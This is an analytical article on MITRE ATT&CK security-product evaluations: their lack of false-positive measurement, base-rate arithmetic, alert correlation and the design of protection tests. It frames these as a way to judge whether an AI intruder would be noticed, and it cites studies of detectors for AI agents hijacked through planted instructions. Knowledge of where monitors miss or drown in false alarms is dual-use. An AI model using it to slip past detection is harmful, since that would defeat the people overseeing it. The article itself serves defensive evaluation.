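# Protection tests and false-positive measurement in the MITRE ATT&amp;CK Evaluations, and what they imply for judging whether an AI intruder was noticed

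## What do ATT&amp;CK Evaluations test, and what did the first rounds leave out?

The ATT&CK Evaluations are public tests of commercial security software, begun in 2018 by MITRE, a US non-profit that manages research centres for the federal government. In each round, MITRE staff imitate the methods of real intruders on a small network, record what each vendor's product showed of the attack, and publish the results free of charge. The early rounds measured only how much of the attack each product detected. The test network had no ordinary office activity, so the results could not show how often a product would raise false alarms. This omission matters when judging whether defenders would notice an intruder, human or AI.

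### Endpoint products and the ATT&CK catalogue

Most of the products tested are endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, where an endpoint is a computer on the network, such as a laptop or a server. An EDR product installs a small program on each endpoint to record events, such as which program started another, under whose account, and with what typed arguments. The product stores much of this activity without raising an alert, and the stored records are called telemetry. When activity looks malicious, the product alerts a human, usually an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC). It can also stop the activity, for instance by killing a program. An alert gives the analyst a reason to start searching, and telemetry helps once the search is under way.

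ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of what intruders do. Frank Duff, who then directed the evaluations, described its origins to Vamosi (2021) in *The Hacker Mind*. About eight years earlier, he had worked on a MITRE team of defenders who assumed that an intruder would eventually get in. He recalled that intruders at the time went undetected for around 210 days on average. MITRE's red team (staff who play the attacker) attacked every other month, and the two sides needed a common vocabulary for what had happened. Their spreadsheet grew into a catalogue of tactics, which are an attacker's goals, and techniques, which are the means of achieving them. Dumping passwords from a computer's memory, for example, is a technique for the tactic of credential access. By 2021, ATT&CK had 14 tactics and more than 200 techniques.

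Existing product tests covered little of this. Mark Dufresne of Endgame, one of the first vendors to take part in MITRE's evaluations, told Dark Reading that established laboratories mainly checked whether a product blocked particular malicious files (*MITRE Changes the Game in Security Product Testing*). An intruder with a stolen password and the tools that come with Windows may not need one.

### How an evaluation runs

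MITRE picks a threat group, collects public reports about it, and uses them to write a plan of attack that reproduces the group's behaviour, though not necessarily its exact tools. For the first round it chose APT3, a group that researchers attribute to China's Ministry of State Security. MITRE's *APT3 Evaluation* describes two scenarios that differ mainly in the software the attackers used to control the victim's machines, which was Cobalt Strike in one and PowerShell Empire in the other. Both begin with the intruder already inside the network. The intruder then explores it, gains higher privileges, steals credentials, moves to other machines and copies files out. The plan divides the attack into steps and sub-steps. Each sub-step is one scripted action, which MITRE scores separately for each product.

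Vendors know the group's name beforehand, as Kaspersky explains in its account of the process. They do not know which of the group's techniques MITRE will choose, according to MITRE's Lex Crumpton, quoted in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*.

Each vendor then gets access to a cyber range, an isolated network for practising attacks. In 2021 it consisted of a few Windows machines and a Linux machine in Microsoft's cloud. "It's not supposed to be realistic," Duff told Vamosi. Vendors install and configure their own products, which makes the results harder to compare. According to Duff, some vendors turn the sensitivity all the way up, while others stay close to the factory settings.

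Vendors turn off blocking for detection tests, because a product that stopped the first action would prevent the later ones and leave MITRE with nothing more to score. Trend Micro, which took part in the second round, compared testing detection with blocking on to testing an upstairs alarm while the attack dog roams downstairs.

MITRE's operators paste in the commands from the plan, then go through the attack with the vendor. They explain what they did and ask what the product recorded. The vendor brings up alerts and telemetry, and MITRE's staff take screenshots. Duff wrote in a 2018 blog post, quoted in *MITRE evaluates Enterprise security products using the ATT&CK Framework* (Paganini, 2018), that MITRE might also suggest to a vendor how its product could have detected the behaviour. This is a sensible way to find out what a product can do, but the vendor's task is far easier than noticing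 an intrusion, because the person at the console knows that an attack took place and roughly where to look.

Vendors also get a second chance at the detection tests. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* reports that in the 2024 round, vendors took the detection tests first, then had a day to add detection rules or collect more telemetry and try again. The protection test, with blocking switched on, came last. Results from the first round already carried a "configuration change" label for detections obtained this way.

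MITRE processes the results, takes feedback and publishes them without scores or rankings. All vendors pay the same fee to take part. Duff told Vamosi that MITRE wanted to present the facts and keep its opinion of the products to itself. This leaves the interpretation to others. Shen (2024) cites the lack of any interpretation from MITRE as a reason for the independent analysis in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*. Most buyers hear from the vendors first, and Duff acknowledged a lot of fatigue with their competing claims of "100% coverage".

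### One sub-step, from command to published result

In sub-step 16.F.1 of the first round, MITRE's operator launched a Windows command shell, the window in which a user types instructions. The operator already controlled a machine through PowerShell Empire, under the account of a user named Bob. An Empire module that starts programs as another user let the operator open the shell, cmd.exe, as the user Kmitnick. The shell called wscript.exe, the Windows program that runs scripts, and the script, autoupdate.vbs, opened a new PowerShell session under Kmitnick's account.

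MITRE sorts what the vendors show into detection categories, which range from none through telemetry to alerts of increasing detail. The first round had labels such as "enrichment" (a record with an explanatory tag) and "general behavior" (an alert that something looks suspicious). From the second round on, the alert categories were general, tactic and technique. BlueVoyant's *Interpreting the 2019/2020 APT29 MITRE ATT&CK Vendor Evaluation Results* explains them by how much an analyst can learn about the attack from each.

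The blog reply-to-all (2019) reproduces MITRE's findings on sub-step 16.F.1 for all twelve vendors in the first round. Every product recorded the event. Six produced only telemetry, though in five of those cases it was linked to an earlier alert. The products from Carbon Black, Endgame, FireEye and McAfee added an explanatory tag. Only two products earned an alert label for the sub-step itself. F-Secure's product flagged cmd.exe because the program that started it was already under suspicion, and Palo Alto Networks' product identified the Empire module. Twelve products or two therefore "detected" this action, depending on which labels are counted.

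According to MITRE's notes on Microsoft's product, the earlier alerts linked to the record had fired on "many PowerShell script executions throughout the day". On the test range, PowerShell was the attacker's tool, so frequent alerts about it were correct. The published results don't show whether the same alerts would be a help or a steady nuisance at an ordinary company, where administrators run PowerShell scripts for routine upkeep.

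Other sub-steps look even less suspicious. In MITRE's *Scenario 1*, the published script for the second round, the operator types "shell" and then "powershell" to open a command shell and then PowerShell on the victim's machine. Forrester points out that launching a shell can be normal or hostile.

### What an attack-only test can count

An action on a network is either malicious or harmless, and a product either reports it or does not. That gives four possible outcomes.

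| | Malicious action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| **Product reports it** | True positive | False positive |
| **Product does not report it** | False negative | True negative |

A test made up entirely of attacker actions fills the left-hand column and leaves the other one empty. From the left-hand column one can work out the detection rate, the share of malicious actions that a product reports:

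detection rate = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

The false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that a product reports as malicious, depends wholly on the right-hand column:

false-positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

If a test includes no harmless actions, the false-positive rate is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, not low. A product that flagged every program on the machine would score a perfect detection rate, and nothing in the results would count against it.

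The first two rounds were tests of this kind. AttackIQ's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Of Cyber Security Products* (2019) notes that the first round's range lacked normal background noise. Kaspersky reports that nobody emulated legitimate activity in the second round either, so everything the products displayed belonged to the attack. Some benign activity did occur, since Windows runs its own services and the second round's script has a MITRE operator log in as the legitimate user and type some text. But MITRE scored products only on the attacker's actions, so the results did not record mistaken alerts. Duff told Vamosi that if a vendor brought up something unrelated during the review, MITRE's staff might reply that it was "just noise" and ask for the evidence they were after.

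### MITRE's stated scope

In the 2018 post that Paganini quotes, MITRE's Duff called the evaluations "narrowly focused on the technical ability to detect adversary behavior". He listed other factors that buyers should weigh for themselves, including cost, the sophistication of their SOC, integration with other tools and "environmental noise". WithSecure's *How to interpret the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation* also reports that MITRE acknowledged the noise-free setting as a limitation.

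Duff gave a general reason, that organisations have different needs and one product may not suit them all. In that passage he did not mention false positives by name or give a separate reason for leaving them out. In 2021 he made much the same case to Vamosi, saying that a product's fit depends on the customer's own users and analysts, which MITRE does not evaluate.

The argument is sound but incomplete. The amount and kind of harmless activity differ between a bank and a software company, so no single false-alarm figure would apply to both. But attacks differ too, and MITRE dealt with that by running one scripted attack against every product. It could have done the same with a script of harmless actions, as it eventually did in 2024.

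Endgame, a participant that Elastic later absorbed, warned about false positives on the day the first results came out. Its post *Putting the MITRE ATT&CK evaluation into context* argued that most of the activity in ATT&CK occurs daily in most enterprises, and that alerting on all of it would overwhelm security teams with false positives. Endgame's product therefore raised no alert when someone ran ipconfig, a standard command that displays network settings, and highlighted the command only if it was connected to something more suspicious. The argument is convenient for a vendor that has gaps to explain, and the post concedes some. It is still a fair warning about the results, since a reader who counts alerts will rank a product that alerts selectively below one that alerts on everything.

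### The seven rounds

MITRE has run seven rounds of the Enterprise series, its tests for corporate networks. The table gives the year of each test, but results often came later. For example, SC Magazine's *What Is MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK* dates the fourth round to late 2021 and its results to March 2022. MITRE's APT3 page gives the vendor count for the first round, and its releases give the counts for the second round, which covered 21 products, and the seventh, in 2025. Duff gave the count for the third. TechSpective's *Who Wins the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2022) gives the 2021 count, and *2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation Results*, from the participant ThreatDown, gives the 2024 count.

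| Year | Group or threat emulated | Vendors | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | APT3 | 12 (7 at first, 5 later) | First public round, detection only |
| 2019 | APT29 | 21 | New alert categories: general, tactic, technique |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 | Optional protection test |
| 2021 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 | Groups linked to ransomware and destructive attacks |
| 2023 | Turla | Unconfirmed | A further espionage group |
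| 2024 | Ransomware including LockBit; North Korean malware | 19 | macOS; harmless background activity, false positives and alert counts |
| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 | Cloud systems; the reconnaissance tactic |

Participation has dropped by almost two thirds since the 2021 round. Trifiletti, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, attributes such variation in participation to the programme's pace and vendors' commercial priorities. The rounds with the most vendors came before MITRE began counting false positives, and for many of those products the series' only public results are for detection and blocking.

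## Why does a detection rate mean little without a false-positive rate?

A product that alerts on everything has a perfect detection rate. But it also alerts on every login, backup and software update, so its alerts don't help an analyst tell whether an intruder is present.

### How far an alert should change one's mind

The likelihood ratio compares how often a product reports malicious actions with how often it reports harmless ones:

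likelihood ratio = detection rate ÷ false-positive rate

The product that alerts on everything has a likelihood ratio of 100% ÷ 100%, or 1, so its alerts are no evidence that an action is malicious. A product that flagged half of all actions at random would also have a ratio of 1. If a product flags 95% of malicious actions and 0.1% of harmless ones, its ratio is 950, meaning that a malicious action is 950 times as likely as a harmless one to set off an alert.

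That is still not the chance that a given alert is right. This chance, the precision, also depends on the base rate, the share of all activity that is malicious. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, connects them. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. The probability that a random action is malicious and sets off an alert is b × d. The probability that it is harmless and sets off an alert is (1 − b) × f. Alerts can arise in no other way, so the share of them that concern a real attack is:

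precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Dividing the true alerts by the false ones gives the same result in the form of odds:

true alerts ÷ false alerts = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (d ÷ f)

The first factor is the odds of an attack before anyone looks at the alert, and the second is the likelihood ratio. In MITRE's first rounds, every action that counted was malicious, so b equals 1 and precision is 100% for any product that detects anything.

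### A million harmless events a day

In a hypothetical company network with one million harmless events and 20 malicious ones a day, the odds that a given event is malicious are 1 to 50,000. A product with a 95% detection rate raises 19 true alerts a day, and the number of false alerts depends on its false-positive rate.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
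|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 19 | 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.002% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 950 | 2% |
| 95% | 0.001% | 19 | 10 | 95,000 | 66% |
| 50% | 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50,000 | 50% |

A product with a false-positive rate of 0.1% correctly ignores 999 of every 1,000 harmless events, but if it sees a million harmless events a day, it still raises 1,000 false alerts. An analyst who opens one of its alerts at random then has about a 2% chance of finding an attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the chance is about 66%.

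In the last row, the detection rate falls by almost half, but precision only drops from 66% to 50%. This is because a detection rate can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 50% can at most double the likelihood ratio. The false-positive rate can fall by a factor of ten several times over, and each fall raises the ratio tenfold.

People use "false alarm rate" for two different numbers: the share of harmless events that set off an alert (0.1% in the second row) and the share of alerts that are false (98% in the same row).

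### Axelsson's argument

Stefan Axelsson's 1999 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies this reasoning to intrusion detection systems, which search logs or network traffic for signs of attack. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

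He then imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, producing a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and, based on an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in logs, about ten records for each. That makes 20 malicious records in a million, the same proportion as in the invented example above. If every ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

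At Axelsson's imaginary site, a system with perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events would produce alarms that are real about 66% of the time. At a detection rate of 70%, which Axelsson thought more realistic, 58% would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, the site's only security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only around 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, and that at this site it would need a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000.

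He also calculated the probability that there is no intrusion when no alarm sounds. It is close to 100% whatever the detection rate, because intrusions are so rare. On his figures, a system that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of events correctly.

The 2000 journal version of Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* compares this requirement with the few published test results. Several systems had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to the target, including the best performer in a large test for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Axelsson doubted that this result would hold on real networks. The test had varied the attacks between the practice data and the final data, but apparently not the harmless traffic, so a system with a narrow definition of normal traffic could easily have done well.

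Axelsson admits that his inputs are guesses, and the number of intrusions is the least certain. But two a day is high for such a small site. If the site suffered one intrusion a month, even a detector with a perfect detection rate and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise about 30 false alarms for each real one, a precision of about 3%.

He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in intrusions. The volume of log data has grown. In *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, Hassan, Bates and Marino recorded an average of 400,000 events per machine per day on 34 computers at the security company Symantec. Product developers were using the machines for their ordinary work while a red team attacked three of them. Over a week, Symantec's EDR product, running 67 rules for ATT&CK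 techniques, raised 58,096 alerts. Only 1,104 came from the attacks, so the precision was 1.9%. The week's log held about 40 million events, so there was roughly one false alert for every 700 events.

Many false alarms arise because detection rules match techniques that are also part of legitimate activity. Hassan and colleagues looked at the ten ATT&CK techniques that known threat groups use most, and judged that six may be harmless in isolation and occur often in normal use. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) concludes that the base-rate fallacy "remains in effect", and that researchers still have no clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

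### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A product's detection rate depends partly on its settings. Many detectors give each event a suspicion score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events. Detectors that match fixed patterns have the same trade-off, because a more general pattern catches more variants of an attack but also more harmless activity.

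A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything, including all benign activity. The diagonal between those corners represents random guessing, so a useful detector's curve lies above it. The likelihood ratio at any point on the curve is the slope of the line from the bottom-left corner to that point.

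Suppose product A detects 95% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and product B detects 80% at 0.001%. On the invented network, A would raise 19 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, while B would raise 16 true alerts and 10 false ones. Either product could still be the better detector, because with a threshold strict enough to match B's false-positive rate, A might detect 85% of attacks or only 40%. The two detection rates are comparable only when both products run at the same false-positive rate.

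MITRE's early rounds did not hold vendors to a fixed false-positive rate. Duff said some vendors turned the sensitivity all the way up. That moved them towards the top right of their curves, but the results did not count the false alarms this setting would cause elsewhere.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The area can be misleading too, because only the far left of the curve matters when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested software that looks for AI agents following instructions an attacker has planted in text the agents read. One detector had an area of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of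 only about 4.

Abbasi and colleagues also changed the mix of harmless sessions while keeping the attack rate at 2%. The same detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the harmless activity in the test as well as on the product, and a tester who picks activity that is easy to tell from attacks will get a flatteringly low rate.

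The base rate can affect precision even more. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of software that looks for such planted instructions in text, one detector's precision was 89% when one input in ten was an attack and 7% when one in a thousand was. The detector was the same in both cases, and both figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 75. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a measure that takes the base rate into account. It is the proportion by which a detector's output reduces uncertainty about whether an intrusion is under way, so a product that alerts on everything scores zero.

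Some defenders would accept many false alarms to avoid a miss. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) favors having analysts sift through extra alerts over tuning the detector more strictly and risking a missed attack, even though its own detector of malicious commands produced far more false positives than expected. That can be reasonable. At a precision of 2%, analysts open about 54 alerts for each real one, and a missed intrusion may well be worse than 54 short investigations. But the team needs enough people to open every alert, and it can't work out how many alerts to expect for each real one from a detection rate alone.

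### Combining weak signals

Analysts rarely judge an alert in isolation. An odd login may mean nothing by itself, but it probably matters if password theft and a large upload follow. Endgame made this argument in 2018 when it defended its decision not to alert on the ipconfig command.

Combining weak signals can improve precision if the signals are independent, because their likelihood ratios then multiply. On the invented network, three such signals might each fire on 80% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones. Any one of them alone would produce 16 true alerts a day and 10,000 false ones. Requiring all three lowers the detection rate from 80% to about 51%, but the alert then fires on only one harmless event in a million. That gives about ten true alerts a day and one false one, a precision of about 91%.

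The condition is that harmless events that trigger one signal are no more likely than others to trigger the next, but an administrator's maintenance script may well trigger all three. Suppose that once a harmless event has triggered the first signal, it has a 50% chance of triggering each of the other two. The combined alert then produces 2,500 false alarms a day, and precision drops to 0.4%.

Hassan and colleagues tested a correlation system, RapSheet, on the Symantec alerts. RapSheet links alerts that share a chain of causes, such as one program starting another, and gives higher scores to groups that follow the usual order of an attack. It condensed the 58,096 alerts into 681 groups, five of which were real attacks. A threshold low enough to keep all five also kept 2.2% of the 676 false groups, or about 15. Analysts would have found five attacks among roughly 20 groups, a precision of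 about 25%, up from 1.9% for single alerts.

The gain is large, but the experiment was small. Three of the five attack groups came from variations on one simulated campaign, and the researchers chose the threshold after they knew which groups were real. The method may also be hard to run at scale. In *Carbon Filter*, Inam, Oliver and colleagues (2025) call this kind of historical tracing prohibitively slow for the data streams that most of the industry uses. In *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry*, Liu, Inam and colleagues (2026) say that tracing causes is much harder on Windows than on the Linux and Unix systems used in most academic research.

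Microsoft reports higher figures for a language-model agent that investigates security incidents, in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026). The agent builds a timeline around an incident, proposes explanations and looks for evidence for and against each. It excludes existing alerts from that evidence so that they do not bias it towards finding an attack. Customers graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and judged 80.1% correct. In a separate test on ten complex incidents, the model reached 64% precision and recovered 44% of the hidden malicious activity when it judged each timeline entry separately. The full investigation raised these figures to 97% and 66%.

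The 80.1% is partly due to the agent examining only incidents that Microsoft's other tools have already prioritized, where the base rate is far higher than in raw activity. The authors also work for Microsoft, and the grades come from customers who chose to give them. Still, the side-by-side comparison is good evidence that combining evidence can improve precision and detection at the same time.

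Correlating alerts can therefore make a product useful even when its individual alerts are noisy. It does little to make a published detection rate more informative, because a test without harmless activity can't measure how many innocent chains of events the product would also have joined into an "attack".

### Events that are not independent

Real events come in clusters, but the calculation treats a million events as separate draws. This makes no difference to average precision, because a million harmless events at a false-positive rate of 0.1% produce 1,000 false alerts on average, whether the alerts are spread evenly or all come from one faulty script on one day.

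Clustering can reduce the work that alerts cause. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, grouped 102 million EDR alerts by the command that triggered them. It found that 1,638 groups of near-identical commands accounted for 54.5% of the alerts. An analyst who has cleared one alert can often dismiss the rest of its group, and software can do this automatically. In tests on customer data, the filter removed 82% of false alerts and wrongly dismissed at most 0.1% of malicious ones. On the invented network, a filter this good would cut 1,000 false alerts to 180 and raise precision from 2% to just under 10%. This helps, but more than 90% of the remaining alerts would still be false.

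Malicious events also cluster, because an intrusion consists of many actions. The defender may need to catch only one of them, so a product with a modest detection rate per sub-step can still have a good chance of catching the intruder. For example, if a product detects 10% of actions and its misses are independent, it has an 88% chance of raising at least one alert during an intrusion of 20 actions.

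The same arithmetic applies to computers without an intruder. Suppose the million harmless events are spread evenly over 100 computers, 10,000 on each. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, each computer raises about ten false alerts a day, and practically all of them raise at least one. The fact that a computer raised an alert that day then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, the same as for the product that alerts on everything. At 0.001%, only about one clean computer in ten raises an alert each day, and the ratio rises to about 9.

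## How do the protection tests work, and what does a block prove?

A false alert wastes an analyst's time, and a mistaken block also stops a colleague's work, so a product needs stronger evidence to block an action than to report it. A test with blocking switched off can't show which attacks the product would have stopped, so MITRE added protection tests in the 2020 round. A block proves that the product stopped one scripted attempt, but on its own it is poor evidence that anyone would have noticed the intruder.

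### Ten cases from the 2020 attack

By 2020, MITRE had handed the evaluations to a new foundation, MITRE Engenuity, which announced the protection tests that February as an optional extra. Duff explained that in earlier rounds, vendors pointed out attacker actions they believed their products would have prevented, and the new tests would show whether they were right.

Microsoft, which took part, said the detection and protection runs used separate environments. For the detection run, it switched off features including antivirus blocking, automatic clean-up and application isolation. For the protection run, it switched everything on, and the operators repeated selected steps from the detection attack.

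John Jiang, a researcher at another participant, CyCraft, explains how the cases worked. MITRE Engenuity split the main 20-step attack into ten cases, five for the criminal group Carbanak and five for FIN7. Of the 29 vendors in the round, 17 took part in these tests. The operators went through each case one action at a time until the product blocked the attack or the case ended. After a block, they did not run the remaining actions, which appear in grey in the published results.

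An action's result was "Blocked" if the product stopped it, "None" if the product let it through, and "Not Applicable" if the product did not run on the operating system in question. "User Consent" meant that the product asked the user what to do. Jiang links this label to techniques that are part of everyday network use but are also useful to intruders. Some vendors prefer to let the user decide whether to allow these techniques.

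Test 3 covered bypassing Windows' permission prompts and then stealing stored passwords. The operators copied Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, to the victim's machine under the name smrs.exe. Twelve of the 17 products deleted the file when it arrived, while four let it land and blocked what came next. Jiang regretted that the results revealed so little about how products handle ambiguous behaviour. For the twelve, "Blocked" means that the product recognized a malicious file, an ability that established laboratories were already testing. An intruder with a less familiar tool might have reached the later actions, which those twelve products were never tested against.

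### The change to micro-emulations

The Wizard Spider and Sandworm round, whose results were published in 2022, had nine protection tests, and 22 of the 30 vendors took them. For the 2023 round, Cybereason advertises "100% Protection". A vendor can earn a perfect score by stopping every case at its first action, but such a score doesn't show how well the product handles an intruder who is already established.

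In 2024, MITRE wrote a separate attack plan for the protection tests, made up of micro-emulations, short chains of related attacker actions that it tests separately. According to MITRE's *Ransomware Protections Micros* (2024), no chain depends on the success of an earlier one, so a product that blocks one chain is still tested on the next. The chains covered three kinds of behaviour: listing and exfiltrating files (sending them out of the network), listing and encrypting files, and spreading automatically to other machines. MITRE assumes in every chain that the intruder has already got past the usual preventive measures. ESET, a participating vendor, counts ten tests.

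Test 1 is a small data theft. Before it begins, the operators place a batch script, a text file of commands that Windows runs in order, on the victim's machine. They also open a command prompt with administrator rights under the account of a user named yoona, as MITRE explains in its walkthrough. MITRE's *Protections Test 1* lists what the script does:

1. It lists the files in the folder that holds every user's documents.
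2. It compresses each user's Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders into zip files.
3. It downloads and configures rclone, a legitimate program for copying files to remote storage.
4. It uses rclone to send the zip files to a server that the operators control.

Forrester names the archiving and the exfiltration as the attack techniques in this test. It lists three others as added noise: using the Windows command shell, copying a tool onto the machine and connecting by remote desktop. The attack script also runs in a command shell and fetches a tool, so the type of action alone does not separate the noise from the attack. The exfiltration is theft because the files go to someone who should not have them. A product can record the destination address, but it may not be able to determine whether yoona's employer approves of it.

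According to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024), the published result is again "Blocked" or "None", together with how far the attack got before the block. That distance matters a good deal in Test 1, because the script may already have uploaded some of the files by the time a product stops it.

### Timing in the 2025 tests

The 2025 round made the timing of blocks a stated aim. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* says that MITRE wanted to measure the attack's impact as well as whether the product stopped it. This included whether the block came before the intruder could steal credentials or gain persistence (a way back in after a restart or a password change). A product that blocks the final upload has still failed in an important respect if the intruder already has an administrator's password.

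Forrester lists seven tests:

| Test | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Credential theft |
| 2 | Identity providers, the services that handle logins for many applications |
| 3 | Movement from unmanaged to managed devices |
| 4 | Malware execution at initial access |
| 5 | Malware execution and lateral movement |
| 6 | False positives |
| 7 | Compromise of an Amazon cloud account |

MITRE dropped Test 2 and used only harmless actions in Test 6, which leaves five tests with results on attacks.

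In MITRE's *Protections Test 7 Scenario*, the intruder logs in with a cloud administrator's stolen account, opens the Amazon console, and creates a role with administrative access and a key pair for starting a new server. These first actions involve no malicious file, unlike the 2020 case of the deleted Mimikatz file. To block them, a product has to detect that they are unusual for this administrator.

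ESET says that in 2025 its product consistently blocked the attacks at the first step. The claim covers only the emulations ESET took part in, but under this design an early block is better than a late one.

### Should a product block an action that may be legitimate?

ESET had been less happy with the 2024 tests. It conceded a few areas for improvement, but complained that the tests mainly used isolated sub-steps, some of them not clearly malicious. It said such actions could be harmless in real use, and blocking them could hurt customers. It argued that intruders' actions build on one another, and that the product's task is to connect them.

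Forrester, a market analyst that does not sell security software, takes a similar view. It supports micro-emulations because they show how well a product blocks each part of an attack, but says expecting a product to block all of them is unrealistic. It gives Test 1 as an example, because archiving data and sending it out of the network is not necessarily malicious. It adds that the test leaves out measures a real company would take over time, such as restricting account permissions and tuning the product to its users' typical activity.

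Microsoft went further and called the test unrepresentative of real attacks. MITRE's operators began with a highly privileged user and programs that carried a trusted certificate, a digital signature that shows where they came from. Microsoft says it sees this combination in harmless use on thousands of Windows machines a day, and that the test gave its product no sign that the user or the certificate had been compromised. It refused to change its product to suit the test because it said this would cause outages for customers. Microsoft has an interest in how the test is judged. Its post advertises 100% detection and zero false positives in the same round but gives no overall figure for blocking.

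In CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*, William Booth, who managed the evaluations at MITRE, defended the focus on later stages by saying that defenders can't assume a product will always stop the intruder's first action. CyberScoop reports that many vendors struggled with attacks at these later stages because ransomware can look like ordinary file encryption.

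Booth is right that the later stages need testing. An intruder may come in through a device that does not run the product, or log in with a stolen password, so there may be no early action to block. A set of separate chains can show how products handle those later stages, which the 2020 design could not show for most products in Test 3.

That doesn't answer the vendors' objection, though. MITRE can assume that an intruder is already inside and still leave in the evidence of how the intruder got there. A real intrusion would often leave behind an odd login or an unfamiliar program, which a product could weigh alongside the upload. A micro-emulation largely removes this history. Failing to block one is therefore weak evidence that the product would fail against a full intrusion, but reasonable evidence that it would fail against an intruder who has left few earlier traces.

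Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, blocking is not always the best response. Write p for the probability that a flagged action is malicious, L for the loss from letting a malicious one continue, and C for the cost of stopping a legitimate one. Blocking is worth it when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If the product with a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the invented network blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 1,000 legitimate actions for every 19 malicious ones. This would be worthwhile only if missing a malicious action did at least 53 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a legitimate one. Alerting is much easier to justify, because a mistaken alert wastes only an analyst's time. For an isolated archive and upload, an alert may well be the right response, but the protection test records it as "None".

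Sophos' *Game of clones* reports that the emulated intruder in the 2025 detection attack ran several commands that legitimate administrators also ran elsewhere in the scenario, including some that list the network's central servers. Sophos judged that the intruder's commands deserved investigation because someone had run them through PowerShell after logging in remotely from an outside address, on a machine where such commands were rare. Without that context, the commands would have been poor grounds for a block.

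The vendors have the stronger argument about isolated steps, but it also lets them blame any missed block on missing context, and the 2024 results can't show whether the product would have used that context. To settle this, MITRE would have to run the same chain twice with blocking on, once alone and once after the earlier stages of the attack.

### Block rates in the Wizard Spider and Sandworm round

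Shen and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. They analysed about 16,400 detection results from 37 vendors across the first four rounds. They also redrew the attack scenarios of the Wizard Spider and Sandworm round as graphs. Each point is an attacker action, and a line joins two actions if one made the other possible, either by starting the program that carried it out or by writing a file it read.

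For blocking, they tabulated all nine protection tests and studied two in detail. For those two, they manually chose the point where the malicious intent became evident. They treated a block before that point as a sign of an aggressive product and a block after it as a sign of a slow one.

| Protection test | Products that blocked | Block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 22 | 95.5% |
| 2 | 21 of 22 | 95.5% |
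| 3 | 16 of 22 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 12 of 22 | 54.5% |
| 5 | 15 of 22 | 68.2% |
| 6 | 20 of 22 | 90.9% |
| 7 (Linux) | 9 of 17 | 52.9% |
| 8 | 20 of 22 | 90.9% |
| 9 | 18 of 22 | 81.8% |

These rates count a block no matter how late in the test it comes. In one of the two attacks that Shen and colleagues studied, the victim opens a Word document that downloads and runs malware. Most products blocked it at the first action, and 19 had done so by the time the malware ran. In the other attack, the intruder logs in by remote desktop with a stolen password, then downloads and runs a malicious program. Only half of the products blocked this attack at the third or fourth action, around when its purpose became evident. The other blocks came later, while the program was collecting information about the system. In the end, 21 of 22 products blocked each attack, so the final rates don't show the delay. Shen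 and colleagues suggest that poor visibility may have contributed to it, since only 64% of products had any record of the third action in the remote-desktop attack.

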